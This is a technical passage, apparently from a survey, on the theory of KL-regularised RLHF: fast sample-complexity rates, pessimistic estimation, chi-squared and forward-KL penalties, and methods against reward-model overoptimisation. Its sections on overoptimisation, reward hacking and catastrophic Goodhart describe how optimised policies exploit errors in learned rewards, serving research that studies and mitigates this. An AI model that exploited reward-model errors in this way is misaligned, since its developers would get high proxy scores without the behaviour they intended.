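Halving the error in r̂ divides the true gap by about four but only halves the first term, the term the proof keeps. Option II's bound also keeps the KL term, but it is still of order 1/√n because the KL term shrinks much faster than the term it offsets. A proof of a rate of order 1/ε has to use the near-cancellation between the two reward errors.

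## Faster rates from the KL penalty

Suppose a prompt has two responses with true rewards 1 and 0, π0 gives each probability one half, and β = 1. The best policy, π⋆, picks the better response 73.1% of the time. A learner that estimates the better response's reward as 0.8 picks it 69.0% of the time and loses 0.0042 in regularised value. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.0010 and 0.00025, so each halving of the error divides the loss by about four.

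The loss is quadratic in the estimation error because the regularised value is smooth around its maximiser π⋆, so a small move away from π⋆ changes the value only to second order. The argmax policy's loss can instead be proportional to the error. If two true rewards differ by 0.1, an estimation error slightly above 0.1 can reverse their order, and the learner then loses the full 0.1. Since errors in estimated rewards shrink like 1/√n, reducing the loss to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples when the loss is proportional to the error, but only 1/ε when it is proportional to the error squared.

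### The quadratic-error lemma

Zhao, Ye and colleagues turned this observation into a general bound. Let r̂ be any estimated reward, π̂ its Gibbs policy, and Δ = r̂ − r⋆ the error. Let μ_t be the Gibbs policy of the intermediate reward r⋆ + tΔ, so that μ_t moves from π⋆ at t = 0 to π̂ at t = 1. Their lemma states that for some t between 0 and 1,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_(μ_t)[Δ²],

where the expectation also averages over prompts.

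A short derivation gives a slightly stronger result. Fix a prompt. By the identity from the previous section, the gap of μ_t is

β KL(μ_t‖π⋆) = t E_(μ_t)[Δ] − β log E_π⋆[exp(tΔ/β)].

As t changes, the derivative of the last term is −E_(μ_t)[Δ], which cancels part of the derivative of the first term. What remains is t times the rate of change of E_(μ_t)[Δ], and that rate is Var_(μ_t)(Δ)/β. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

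J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫ t · Var_(μ_t)(Δ) dt.

The weights t integrate to 1/2, so the gap equals Var_(μ_t)(Δ)/(2β) for some t. A variance is at most the mean square, so the lemma follows with a factor of 2 to spare. (The equality printed in the paper omits a factor of t, but the inequality is correct.)

The variance form also explains why comparisons can be enough. Bradley-Terry labels cannot correct an error that is the same for every response to a prompt, but such an error has no variance, so it does not add to the loss. In the opening example, with an estimate of 0.8, the variance form gives between 0.0039 and 0.0043, depending on t. The lemma's mean square gives about 0.028, roughly seven times the true loss.

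### Two-stage mixed sampling

The lemma averages the squared error over responses from μ_t, which depends on the unknown reward, but the data usually come from π0. Under all-policy coverage with limit D², E_(μ_t)[Δ²] is at most D² times the mean squared error on the data. A learner that samples only from π0 then needs on the order of D² log N/(βε) ratings, where N is the covering number of the reward class.

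Zhao, Ye and colleagues reduce this with a second round of data collection.

1. Draw m prompts with responses from π0, collect ratings, and fit a first reward estimate r̂₀ by least squares.
2. Draw n more prompts with responses from the Gibbs policy of r̂₀, and collect ratings for them.
3. Refit the reward on both sets together and return its Gibbs policy.

For rewards in a fixed range, their theorem guarantees a regularised gap of order ε with

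m of order (D²/β²) log(N/δ) and n of order (1/(βε)) log(N/δ).

The first stage needs only enough data to bring the error at every response below β. Coverage makes this possible because the squared error at any response is at most D² times the average squared error on the data, which is of order log N/m. Once r̂₀ and an intermediate reward are both within β of the truth, they differ by at most 2β at each response. This changes the unnormalised weights of their Gibbs policies by a factor of at most e² and the normaliser by at most another e². Each μ_t therefore produces any response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as the policy that gathered the second dataset, so the second stage covers the relevant policies up to a constant that does not depend on D.

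The total sample size depends additively on coverage, since D² multiplies a term that does not grow as ε shrinks. With comparison data, the sample sizes gain a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. The definition of coverage in this case ignores errors that depend only on the prompt. The scheme needs two rounds of annotation, which suits developers who cannot collect labels while the model is changing.

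An additive term can still be large. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, D² is at least 4,096 and log N is roughly the same size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the first stage takes 1.7 billion ratings and the second takes 4.1 million. Sampling from π0 alone would take 17 billion. The second stage needs more ratings than the first only when ε is below β/D², or about 0.00002. At any accuracy a developer is likely to want, most of the ratings are therefore used in the first stage, and their number doesn't depend on ε.

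### How much the penalty can save

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every method needs at least on the order of

min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

samples on some problem, with ratings or with comparisons. The two terms are equal at ε = β. The fast rate therefore begins only when the target gap is smaller than β, and it then saves a factor of β/ε, which is ten at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

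A problem with two responses shows where the two terms come from. Suppose π0 gives each response probability 1/2 and the true rewards differ by w, but the learner cannot tell which response is better. Its safest choice is to stay with π0, which falls short of the optimum by β log cosh(w/(2β)) whichever response is better. Liu uses this quantity to prove lower bounds for sequential problems. Without the penalty, choosing each response with probability 1/2 falls short by w/2.

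| Reward difference w | Loss without a penalty | Loss in regularised value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Doubling w quadruples the regularised loss when w is well below β, but when w is several times β, the loss is only slightly less than without a penalty. With m ratings, no learner can reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√m, so the unavoidable loss is of order 1/(βm) or 1/√m, whichever is smaller. Repeating the problem over many prompts, each with its own unknown sign, introduces a factor of log N.

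This lower bound leaves open how coverage matters. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that for a learner with a fixed dataset from π0, it has to multiply the whole expression. For any limit C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), there are problems where the density ratio of π⋆ is at most C and every method needs at least on the order of

C log N · min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² )

samples once ε is small enough. The two-stage scheme escapes this bound because its second round samples responses that π0 rarely gives. Together, the results show a provable advantage for collecting new responses during training, even when the learner does nothing deliberate to explore.

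### Pessimism for a fixed dataset

Offline, the learner has no second round. The data cover π⋆ at best, and the lemma asks about μ_t. Zhao, Ji and colleagues solve this with pessimism, in an algorithm called KL-PCB. It fits a reward r̄ to the ratings by least squares and subtracts a penalty from each response,

r̂(x,a) = r̄(x,a) − b·D(x,a),

where b is of order √(log(N/δ)/n) and D(x,a) is the square root of the coverage ratio at that response. It then returns the Gibbs policy of r̂. For linear rewards this is nearly the same as Option II of Offline GSHF, so the faster rate comes mainly from a new proof.

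With high probability the penalty exceeds the estimation error everywhere, so Δ = r̂ − r⋆ is never positive. Now follow the mean squared error as t moves from 0 to 1. Its derivative at each prompt is

(1/β) ( E[Δ³] − E[Δ²]·E[Δ] ),

with expectations under μ_t. The bracket is the covariance of Δ² and Δ. A variable that is never positive has a smaller square the larger it is, so this covariance cannot be positive. To check, let Δ′ be an independent copy of Δ. Twice the covariance equals

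E[(Δ² − Δ′²)(Δ − Δ′)] = E[(Δ + Δ′)(Δ − Δ′)²] ≤ 0.

The mean squared error is therefore largest at t = 0, where μ_t is π⋆, and the lemma becomes

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_π⋆[(r̂ − r⋆)²].

The bound no longer involves the unknown intermediate policy. Since the error at each response is at most 2b·D(x,a), the gap is at most 4b²/β times the average of D²(x,a) over responses from π⋆. If D²_π⋆ denotes that average, the theorem gives a sample complexity of order D²_π⋆ log N/(βε) and requires only single-policy coverage.

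The sign of the reward error can matter a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward 0.5 and a bad one with reward 0, which π0 gives 99% and 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, π⋆ gives the bad response with probability 0.00007. A learner that overestimates the bad response's reward by 1 gives that response 60% of the time and has a regularised gap of 0.51. A learner that underestimates it by 1 has a gap of 0.000007. Both learners have the same mean squared error under π⋆, but the inequality above holds only for the one that underestimates.

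The older analysis still gives a smaller bound at some accuracies. Option I, which penalises the policy as a whole, has a bound of order dΛ(π⋆)²/ε² and needs coverage only of π⋆'s average features, whereas KL-PCB's bound needs coverage of individual responses. For a linear class, log N is of order d, so if we ignore the difference between ratings and comparisons, KL-PCB's bound is smaller only when ε < β·Λ(π⋆)²/D²_π⋆. With D²_π⋆ = 4,096, Λ(π⋆) = 10 and β = 0.1, this requires ε below about 0.0024.

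Zhao, Ji and colleagues ran simulations with two responses, averaging each point over 100 trials. The gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and poorer coverage raised it without changing the slope. This confirms the arithmetic on a problem taken from their own lower-bound proof. They also ran a slightly less artificial test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, comparing a uniform reference policy with one that put half its probability on a single action. The choice of policy made a considerable difference to the gap in small samples and much less in large ones. In an appendix, they extend the algorithm and its 1/ε rate to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

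### Penalties with more or less curvature

Reverse KL is one of a family of penalties called f-divergences, E_π0[f(π/π0)] for a convex function f. For reverse KL, f(u) = u log u, whose second derivative is 1/u. The curvature fades as a response becomes much more likely than it was under π0, and those are the responses on which the data are thin. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also study functions whose second derivative never falls below some α > 0. One is f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, which gives the χ² divergence and has α = 1. For this group, they bound the gap by a multiple of

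(1/(αβ)) E_π0[(r̂ − r⋆)²].

The average is now over π0, which generated the data. The least-squares estimate can be used without pessimism, and log N/(αβε) samples suffice without any coverage condition. A matching lower bound shows this rate is the best possible.

Forward KL is at the other extreme, because the second derivative of f(u) = −log u is 1/u², which shrinks even faster as u grows. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the first 1/ε bounds for it, improving on the earlier 1/ε². Their algorithm is again pessimistic, but the proof doesn't use an intermediate policy. The upper bound has an extra factor of C, the density ratio of the best policy, and the lower bound matches it only in the dependence on β and ε. They assume that π0 gives every response some probability. Without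 this assumption, the data may not determine the best policy, because forward KL doesn't put an infinite penalty on responses that π0 never produces.

The three penalties have different optimal policies, so a fast rate for one is not directly comparable with a fast rate for another. Suppose one response has reward 1, all the others have reward 0, and β = 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy under each penalty gives the response with reward 1.

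| Penalty | Largest possible density ratio | If π0 gives it 0.1% of the time | If π0 gives it 0.0001% of the time | Coverage factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 11 | 1.1% | 0.0011% | None |
| Reverse KL | 22,000 | 96% | 2.2% | D²_π⋆ |
| Forward KL | No limit | 90% | 90% | C·D²_π⋆ |

The χ² penalty needs no coverage because it keeps the policy mostly within the region that π0 covers. At β = 0.1, it can make a response at most 1 + 1/β = 11 times as likely as under π0. The guarantee is easy to obtain because the target is modest. A developer who wanted the rare response would have to lower β considerably, which raises the bound again.

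### Exact rates for tables of responses

Zhao, Ji and colleagues' upper bound contains D²_π⋆ and their lower bound contains C, so a gap remains between them. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close it for problems with S prompts, A responses and a separate reward for each pair. They run KL-PCB with a simpler penalty, of order 1/√k for a response with k ratings, and show that the gap is of order

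min( SAC/(βn), √(SAC/n) )

up to logarithms. They prove lower bounds of the same size. The change from one expression to the other happens when n is about SAC/β², where both equal β. The general theorem, applied to the same tables, has an additional factor of SA, because it guards against errors in the whole reward class at once.

The lower bound uses a different hard problem on each side of the change. With one prompt and a uniform π0, a strong penalty keeps the best policy near π0, so every response gets some probability and the learner has to get all the rewards right. Suppose a constant fraction of the A responses have rewards above or below 1/2 by a small amount Δ. Each response has about n/A ratings, so the learner cannot detect a Δ of order √(A/n). Each mistake lowers the regularised objective by about Δ²/(βA), and order A mistakes lower it by order A/(βn) in total.

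When the penalty is weak, the hard problems have many equally good responses. As β approaches zero, the Gibbs policy approaches π0 restricted to the set of best responses. If 100 of 300 responses are best, the density ratio of this policy is 3, whereas a policy that always gives one best response has a ratio of 300. Because C refers to a different policy in each case, the lack of a factor of A in the known rate without a penalty, √(SC/n), does not imply that a tiny penalty makes learning harder. In the example, AC is 900 with the penalty and C is 300 without it, so the two bounds differ by less than a factor of two.

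Without pessimism, a learner can still reach a 1/ε rate if its estimates stay between 0 and 1, because the density ratio of every μ_t is then at most e^(1/β). The lemma then gives a sample complexity of order e^(1/β) log N/(βε). Ji and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues with a bound of this form for comparisons. The factor e^(1/β) is about 2.7 at β = 1, where pessimism makes little difference, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

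The exponential factor grows much larger over several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's long-run value one observation at a time, on a fixed dataset with H steps per episode. Its sample bound for the plain version is on the order of e^(H(H+1)/β)·H⁸SAC/(βε), up to logarithms, where S now counts states. With five steps and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 10 trillion. The bound for the pessimistic version is on the order of H⁷SAC/(βε), with no exponential factor. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the plain version needs that many samples.

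### Sequential problems with a simulator

Conversations bring in a further source of error, the user's replies. Liu isolates it by assuming that the rewards are known and that a simulator can produce the next state for any state and action. The learner draws n next states for each of the K state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and returns the best regularised policy for the estimated problem. Future rewards are discounted, and H is the effective number of steps. Up to logarithms, the gap from the worst starting state is at most of order

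min( √(H³/n), H³/(βn) )

once n exceeds a multiple of H. No method does better in the worst case, even one that chooses where to sample as it goes, provided ε is not too large. The total number of samples is therefore of order KH³/(ε·max(ε, β)). The best earlier fast rate had H⁵ in place of H³.

The direct approach takes the largest squared error in the estimated long-run values, which is of order H³/n, and sums it over H steps, giving a bound of order H⁴/(βn). But the errors at successive states are related, because each state's value includes the values of the states that follow it. Liu writes the accumulated error along a trajectory as a sum of uncorrelated terms whose squares add up to less than H times the largest squared error.

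In simulations on the problem used for the lower bound, Liu varied n from 100 to 30 million, and the measured gap stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula. As H rose from 20 to 320, the fast-regime constant grew like H^3.02, but only like H^2.06 in a version where no state can occur twice. For all problems without repeated states, Liu proves a bound of order H²/(βn) in large samples. The smaller exponent applies to language models because their state is the entire conversation so far, which never recurs. The result shows how the horizon and β interact, but the number of pairs K is astronomically large for text, so it can't be used to estimate how many conversations to collect. It also doesn't account for learning the reward from people.

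### The regularised value as a yardstick

All these fast rates measure the gap in regularised value. A developer may instead want the expected true reward to be within ε of the best possible. Let π_b be the policy with the highest expected reward, let L = E[KL(π_b‖π0)], and let ε′ be the regularised gap of π̂. By the inequality from the previous section,

V(π_b) − V(π̂) ≤ βL + ε′,

which is at most ε if β = ε/(2L) and ε′ = ε/2,

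so that 1/(βε′) = 4L/ε².

The rate is back to 1/ε². Coverage also gets worse, because π⋆ moves away from π0 and towards the highest-reward responses as β shrinks. Liu makes the same point for sequential problems with a uniform reference policy, where the required β is about ε/(H log A) for A actions.

A better choice of β cannot avoid this in general. With two responses, an even π0 and a reward difference w, the Gibbs policy of the true reward falls short of the best expected reward by w/(1 + e^(w/β)). The shortfall is largest when w is about 1.28β, where it is about 0.28β. So even a learner that knew the true reward and used this policy would need β below about 3.6ε to be within ε of the best expected reward on every such problem. The lower bound for the pessimistic MLE concerns expected reward, so it rules out any rate better than 1/ε² in the worst case, whatever objective the learner optimises.

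Some problems are easier. If the better of the two responses has a reward 1 higher, the shortfall at β = 0.1 is 0.00005, so β can stay at 0.1 unless ε is tiny. The same gap between the best and second-best responses gives fast rates even without a penalty. For long texts, the difficulty is more often a large L. For the earlier policy that always gives one 100-token answer, L is about 69, so guaranteeing ε = 0.1 through these inequalities requires β ≈ 0.0007, about 140 times smaller than the value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

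When β is large, the regularised gap is misleading in the other direction, because it is small even for the untuned model π0. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact formula for the gap shows that π0 is never more than 1/(8β) below the best regularised value, since a variable with range 1 has variance at most 1/4. At β = 12.5, π0 therefore has a regularised gap of at most 0.01 before any labels are collected. Liu proves the corresponding bound of H³/(8β) for sequential problems. The sample complexity of order 1/(βε) falls as β rises partly because π0 has a smaller gap to close.

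Holding the distance to π⋆ fixed removes this effect. A regularised gap of ε corresponds to a divergence of κ = ε/β from π⋆, so reaching a given κ takes on the order of log N/(β²κ) samples when coverage is good. Halving β then quadruples the data required. If a developer regards closeness to π0 as part of the goal and sets β accordingly, the saving over 1/ε² is real. The saving is in the data needed to learn the best compromise between reward and drift from π0, and the reward that compromise achieves depends on β and π0.

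## Practical substitutes for an exact confidence bound

The pessimistic methods described so far require a measure of how uncertain the estimated reward is at each response. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, computing this means inverting a matrix with about 17 million entries. For all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter reward model, the matrix would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. FREEHAND avoids this matrix but has to search over every network whose likelihood is close to the maximum. Developers therefore rely on safeguards that take less computation, and theorists have tried to work out which of these still act as lower confidence bounds.

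### Measured overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a policy too strongly against a learned reward. Doing this with human labels would have required too many of them, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimised against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-k sampling. As the policy moved away from π0, its gold reward rose at first but stalled or fell beyond some distance, which they call overoptimisation.

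Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from π0. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold reward with the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. It is back at zero, the level of the untuned model, when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

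Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that tune a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the curve's exact shape.

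### The KL penalty as pessimism

The KL penalty in RLHF already acts as a safeguard. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that π0 gives often. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty is too weak for this purpose.

The problem with the KL penalty is that it grows more slowly than the error in the estimated reward as a response becomes rarer. Suppose the comparisons come from π0, which gives some response with probability p. In n comparisons the response appears about 2np times, so the error in its estimated reward is of order 1/√(np). A policy that always gives this response incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/p). If p falls from 1% to one in a million, the error grows by a factor of 100, but the penalty only triples.

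Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses to one prompt. Half the time, π0 gives a safe response with reward 1/2. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner isn't told which. A filler response with reward 0 takes up the remaining probability. The chance that neither rare response appears in n comparisons is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is between 6% and 14%. When neither appears, both possible reward functions fit the data equally well, so no method can identify the good rare response. The learner may pick the wrong reward function, but a cautious learner would choose the safe response.

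The table shows what happens at n = 1,000 if the learner picks the wrong reward function. The loss is how far the expected true reward falls below that of the safe response. The last two columns use Huang and colleagues' proposed penalty, which adds a χ² term to the KL divergence.

| β | KL only: chance of the bad rare response | KL only: loss | χ² and KL: chance of the bad rare response | χ² and KL: loss |
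|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.067 | 0.3% | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 3% | 0.030 | 0.2% | 0.068 |

The KL-penalised policy follows the wrong reward when β is small and gives the filler response too often when β is large. The best compromise is near β = 1/log n, where the loss is about 1/√n. This rate is respectable, so the one-prompt version does not rule out a well-tuned KL penalty.

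The full proof adds a second prompt, on which the safe response leads by only about 0.35/log n. A β large enough to protect the policy on the first prompt is too large to exploit that small lead on the second, so the loss is at least of order 1/log n for every β. With a million comparisons, the loss is about 0.006 at the best β, compared with about 0.00006 for the combined penalty at β = 0.001.

This argument is about expected true reward when the KL penalty is the only safeguard. A pessimistic method such as KL-PCB can still use the KL penalty alongside a separate penalty for uncertainty.

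### The chi-squared penalty

Let C(π) be the average of π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over prompts x and responses a drawn from π. This average density ratio never exceeds the maximum ratio used earlier, and the χ² divergence of π from π0 equals (C(π) − 1)/2.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error in estimated reward differences between pairs of responses from π0. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error between a response from π and one from π0 is at most ε√C(π). For the learned policy π̂, the penalty offsets this error, leaving at most

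ε√C(π̂) − (β/2)C(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β),

apart from a constant that cancels. The right-hand side does not depend on how far π̂ has moved, so the data need to cover only the comparison policy. The KL divergence cannot do the same, because it is at most log C(π̂), which grows more slowly than √C(π̂).

Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called χPO by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model. It uses the Gibbs formula to write the reward as β log(π/π0) plus a function of the prompt, and chooses the policy under which the observed comparisons are most likely. χPO replaces log z with φ(z) = z + log z, where z is the density ratio, and maximises

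Σ_i log σ( clip[ βφ(z_i^w) − βφ(z_i^l) ] ).

Here z_i^w and z_i^l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and the clip limits their difference term to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward. The term z comes from the χ² penalty and log z from the KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy could give some responses probability zero, and the formula linking policy and reward would not hold for those responses.

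The theorem assumes that the learner's class Π contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty, and that the reward differences implied by policies in Π never exceed W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in expected true reward to any policy π is then at most of order

W e^(2R) √(C(π)·L/n) + β·C(π) + W² e^(4R) L/(βn),

where L = log(|Π|/δ). If the developer chooses β with a particular π in mind, the gap is of order √(C(π)/n). Choosing β in proportion to 1/√n, without knowing C(π), gives the slightly worse C(π)/√n for all policies at once.

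Best-of-16 sampling has C = 256/31 ≈ 8.3 if there are no ties, so it is a realistic comparison policy. However, the constants in the bound are impractically large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and W = 2, the published version of the first term falls to 0.1 for this policy only after about 370 million comparisons per unit of L.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 training comparisons. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries for 512 prompts. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

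| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better than DPO, but the best results of the two methods are about equal. A given β also imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, so comparing the methods row by row favours χPO when DPO has too little regularisation. Huang and colleagues also tuned the form of the penalty for χPO in each setting. The listed settings suggest that only the runs with β = 0.05 and two passes used the χ² penalty itself, and that the others used a weaker one. The experiment therefore supports penalties stronger than KL in general more than it supports the exact algorithm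 in the theorem.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The theorems above assume bounded rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, drop this assumption and find a different weakness in the KL penalty. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of drawing a value above t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−st) with s > 0.

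If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under π0, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above t from q, its value under π0, to c/t. The average score rises by at least about c, and the divergence is roughly (c/t) log(c/(tq)).

Suppose q = t^(−3) and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gives these high-scoring responses 1% of the time and has a divergence of 0.15. At t = 100,000, the divergence is 0.002. If the tail were exponential, with q = e^(−t), any policy that raised the average score by 10 would need a divergence of at least 7.6.

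When the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, these policies barely change the average true reward, because they hardly differ from π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. On a prompt with heavy-tailed scores, the Gibbs normaliser Z(x) is infinite for every β, so the regularised problem has no solution.

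A χ² penalty prevents this if the error has finite variance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from π0 to π changes any quantity's average by at most its standard deviation under π0 times the square root of twice the χ² divergence. In the example at t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 but the χ² divergence is about 50,000.

Kwa and colleagues also give a positive result for KL. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward under the Gibbs policy grows without limit as β falls. The last step of the published proof is circular, but the result follows directly when the Gibbs policy exists for every β. The factor exp((r⋆ + error)/β) splits into a true-reward term and an error term, so an independent error does not affect which true rewards the policy favours.

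An error that averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all the very high scores belong to responses whose true reward is at most 1. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 (the paper gives 0), whereas with no error it would grow without limit.

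To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a response that the larger model scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The response had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.019.

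These tests suggest that the extreme failure is rare with current methods, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They don't explain the milder decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in those experiments the errors depended on the true reward, so that text with a large positive error also tended to be bad.

### Adversarial rewards and the supervised loss

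Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, take a route closer to FREEHAND, but without a confidence set. They let an adversary choose any reward in the class and charge it for fitting the comparisons badly. The learner solves

max_π min_r { η( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β E[KL(π‖π0)] ) + L(r) }.

L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood, η sets the balance between the two parts, and E_base averages over a baseline policy. The baseline can be the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset.

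With η and β of order 1/√n, the gap in expected true reward between a policy π and the learned policy shrinks like 1/√n. The bound depends on the KL divergence of π from π0 and on Λ(π)², where Λ(π) is the coverage number based on error ratios. FREEHAND's bound has Λ(π) in place of its square. The square comes from a trade-off in the adversary's choice of reward. A reward with root-mean-square error ε on the data can understate the value of π by up to Λε, but it fits the comparisons worse by an amount of order ε². Dividing this loss of fit by η gives the adversary a net advantage of about Λε − ε²/η, which is at most ηΛ²/4. Setting η proportional to 1/Λ would remove the square, but the learner would have to know Λ.

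This problem is still hard to solve for a large network, so Liu, Lu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the Gibbs policy, and substituting its formula removes the reward from the problem. The learner then minimises

DPO loss − ηβ E_base[log π(a|x)].

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. A developer can therefore add pessimism by continuing to train on good answers while tuning on comparisons. Under the theorem's choices of η and β, the weight of the supervised term shrinks at a rate of 1/n.

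Suppose, for example, that there are three responses, a, b and c, and that the data contain only one comparison, in which the labeller preferred a to b. Any policy that never gives b minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives c half the time, even if c is the worst response. The supervised term rewards a higher probability for a, so the learned policy always gives a.

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum is valid if the class of rewards is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not. Huang and colleagues show that the supervised loss can fail without convexity, using their two-prompt example with only two reward functions in the class. If the data omit both rare responses, the two reward functions have the same combined loss. The learner may therefore return the Gibbs policy of the wrong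 reward function, and its loss is at least of order 1/log n for every β and η.

In the original order, the learner chooses a policy before the adversary chooses a reward. Favouring either rare response is then a mistake, because the adversary can make that response worthless. After the exchange, the learner has to commit to one reward function. If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, both rare responses would score 1/2, no better than the safe response, and the resulting policy would seldom give them. The counterexample therefore depends on the class lacking this average. Large networks may approximate such averages well enough in practice, but nobody has proved this.

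Liu, Lu and colleagues report that adding the supervised loss to DPO gave better results than DPO alone in experiments based on two chat models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Zephyr-7B-gemma. Results improved on data like the training set and on the standard benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) arrive at nearly the same offline method in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* by adjusting the reward estimate. They add a multiple of the best value attainable under a reward to its negative log-likelihood. When two rewards fit the comparisons equally well, the learner therefore chooses the one with the lower best attainable value. Reversing the sign of the added term gives an optimistic method for online learning. According to Huang and colleagues, the offline guarantee covers linear rewards, so the maximum and minimum can be exchanged in that setting.

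### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models, trained with different random initialisations or on different samples of the data. Each response is scored by the lowest estimate or by the average minus a multiple of the spread. With a linear reward and plenty of data, the spread across resampled datasets approximates the confidence width that the pessimistic MLE computes, but there is no comparable guarantee for neural networks.

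An ensemble can be overconfident in the earlier three-response example, where the bad response C wins its only comparison. If every model trains on the full dataset, which includes C's win, the models may all agree in overrating C. Resampling the comparisons helps, because about 37% of the resampled datasets omit this one. With five models, the chance that at least one trains without it is about 90%. That model's estimate for C depends on its initialisation and regularisation, because its dataset has no comparisons involving C.

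Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite two experimental studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. According to the second study's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

An alternative that needs less compute is to treat the reward model's last hidden layer as fixed features and apply the linear formula to them. This requires only one model and a d × d matrix. It accounts for uncertainty in the last layer's weights but not in the features, so it can be overconfident about text that the network represents badly.

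*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Its method, PET, first fits a reward model in the usual way. It then alternates between selecting high-scoring responses from π0 by rejection sampling and taking a gradient step on the reward model's loss. Finally, the developer tunes the policy with PPO, in principle without a KL penalty, because the reward is already pessimistic.

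The lack of a penalty in the last stage calls for some caution, particularly with PPO. Best-of-k rejection sampling seldom finds a response whose probability under π0 is much less than 1/k. PPO without a penalty can still move towards such a response, whose score may never have been tested during the pessimistic training.

### How much reward the data can support

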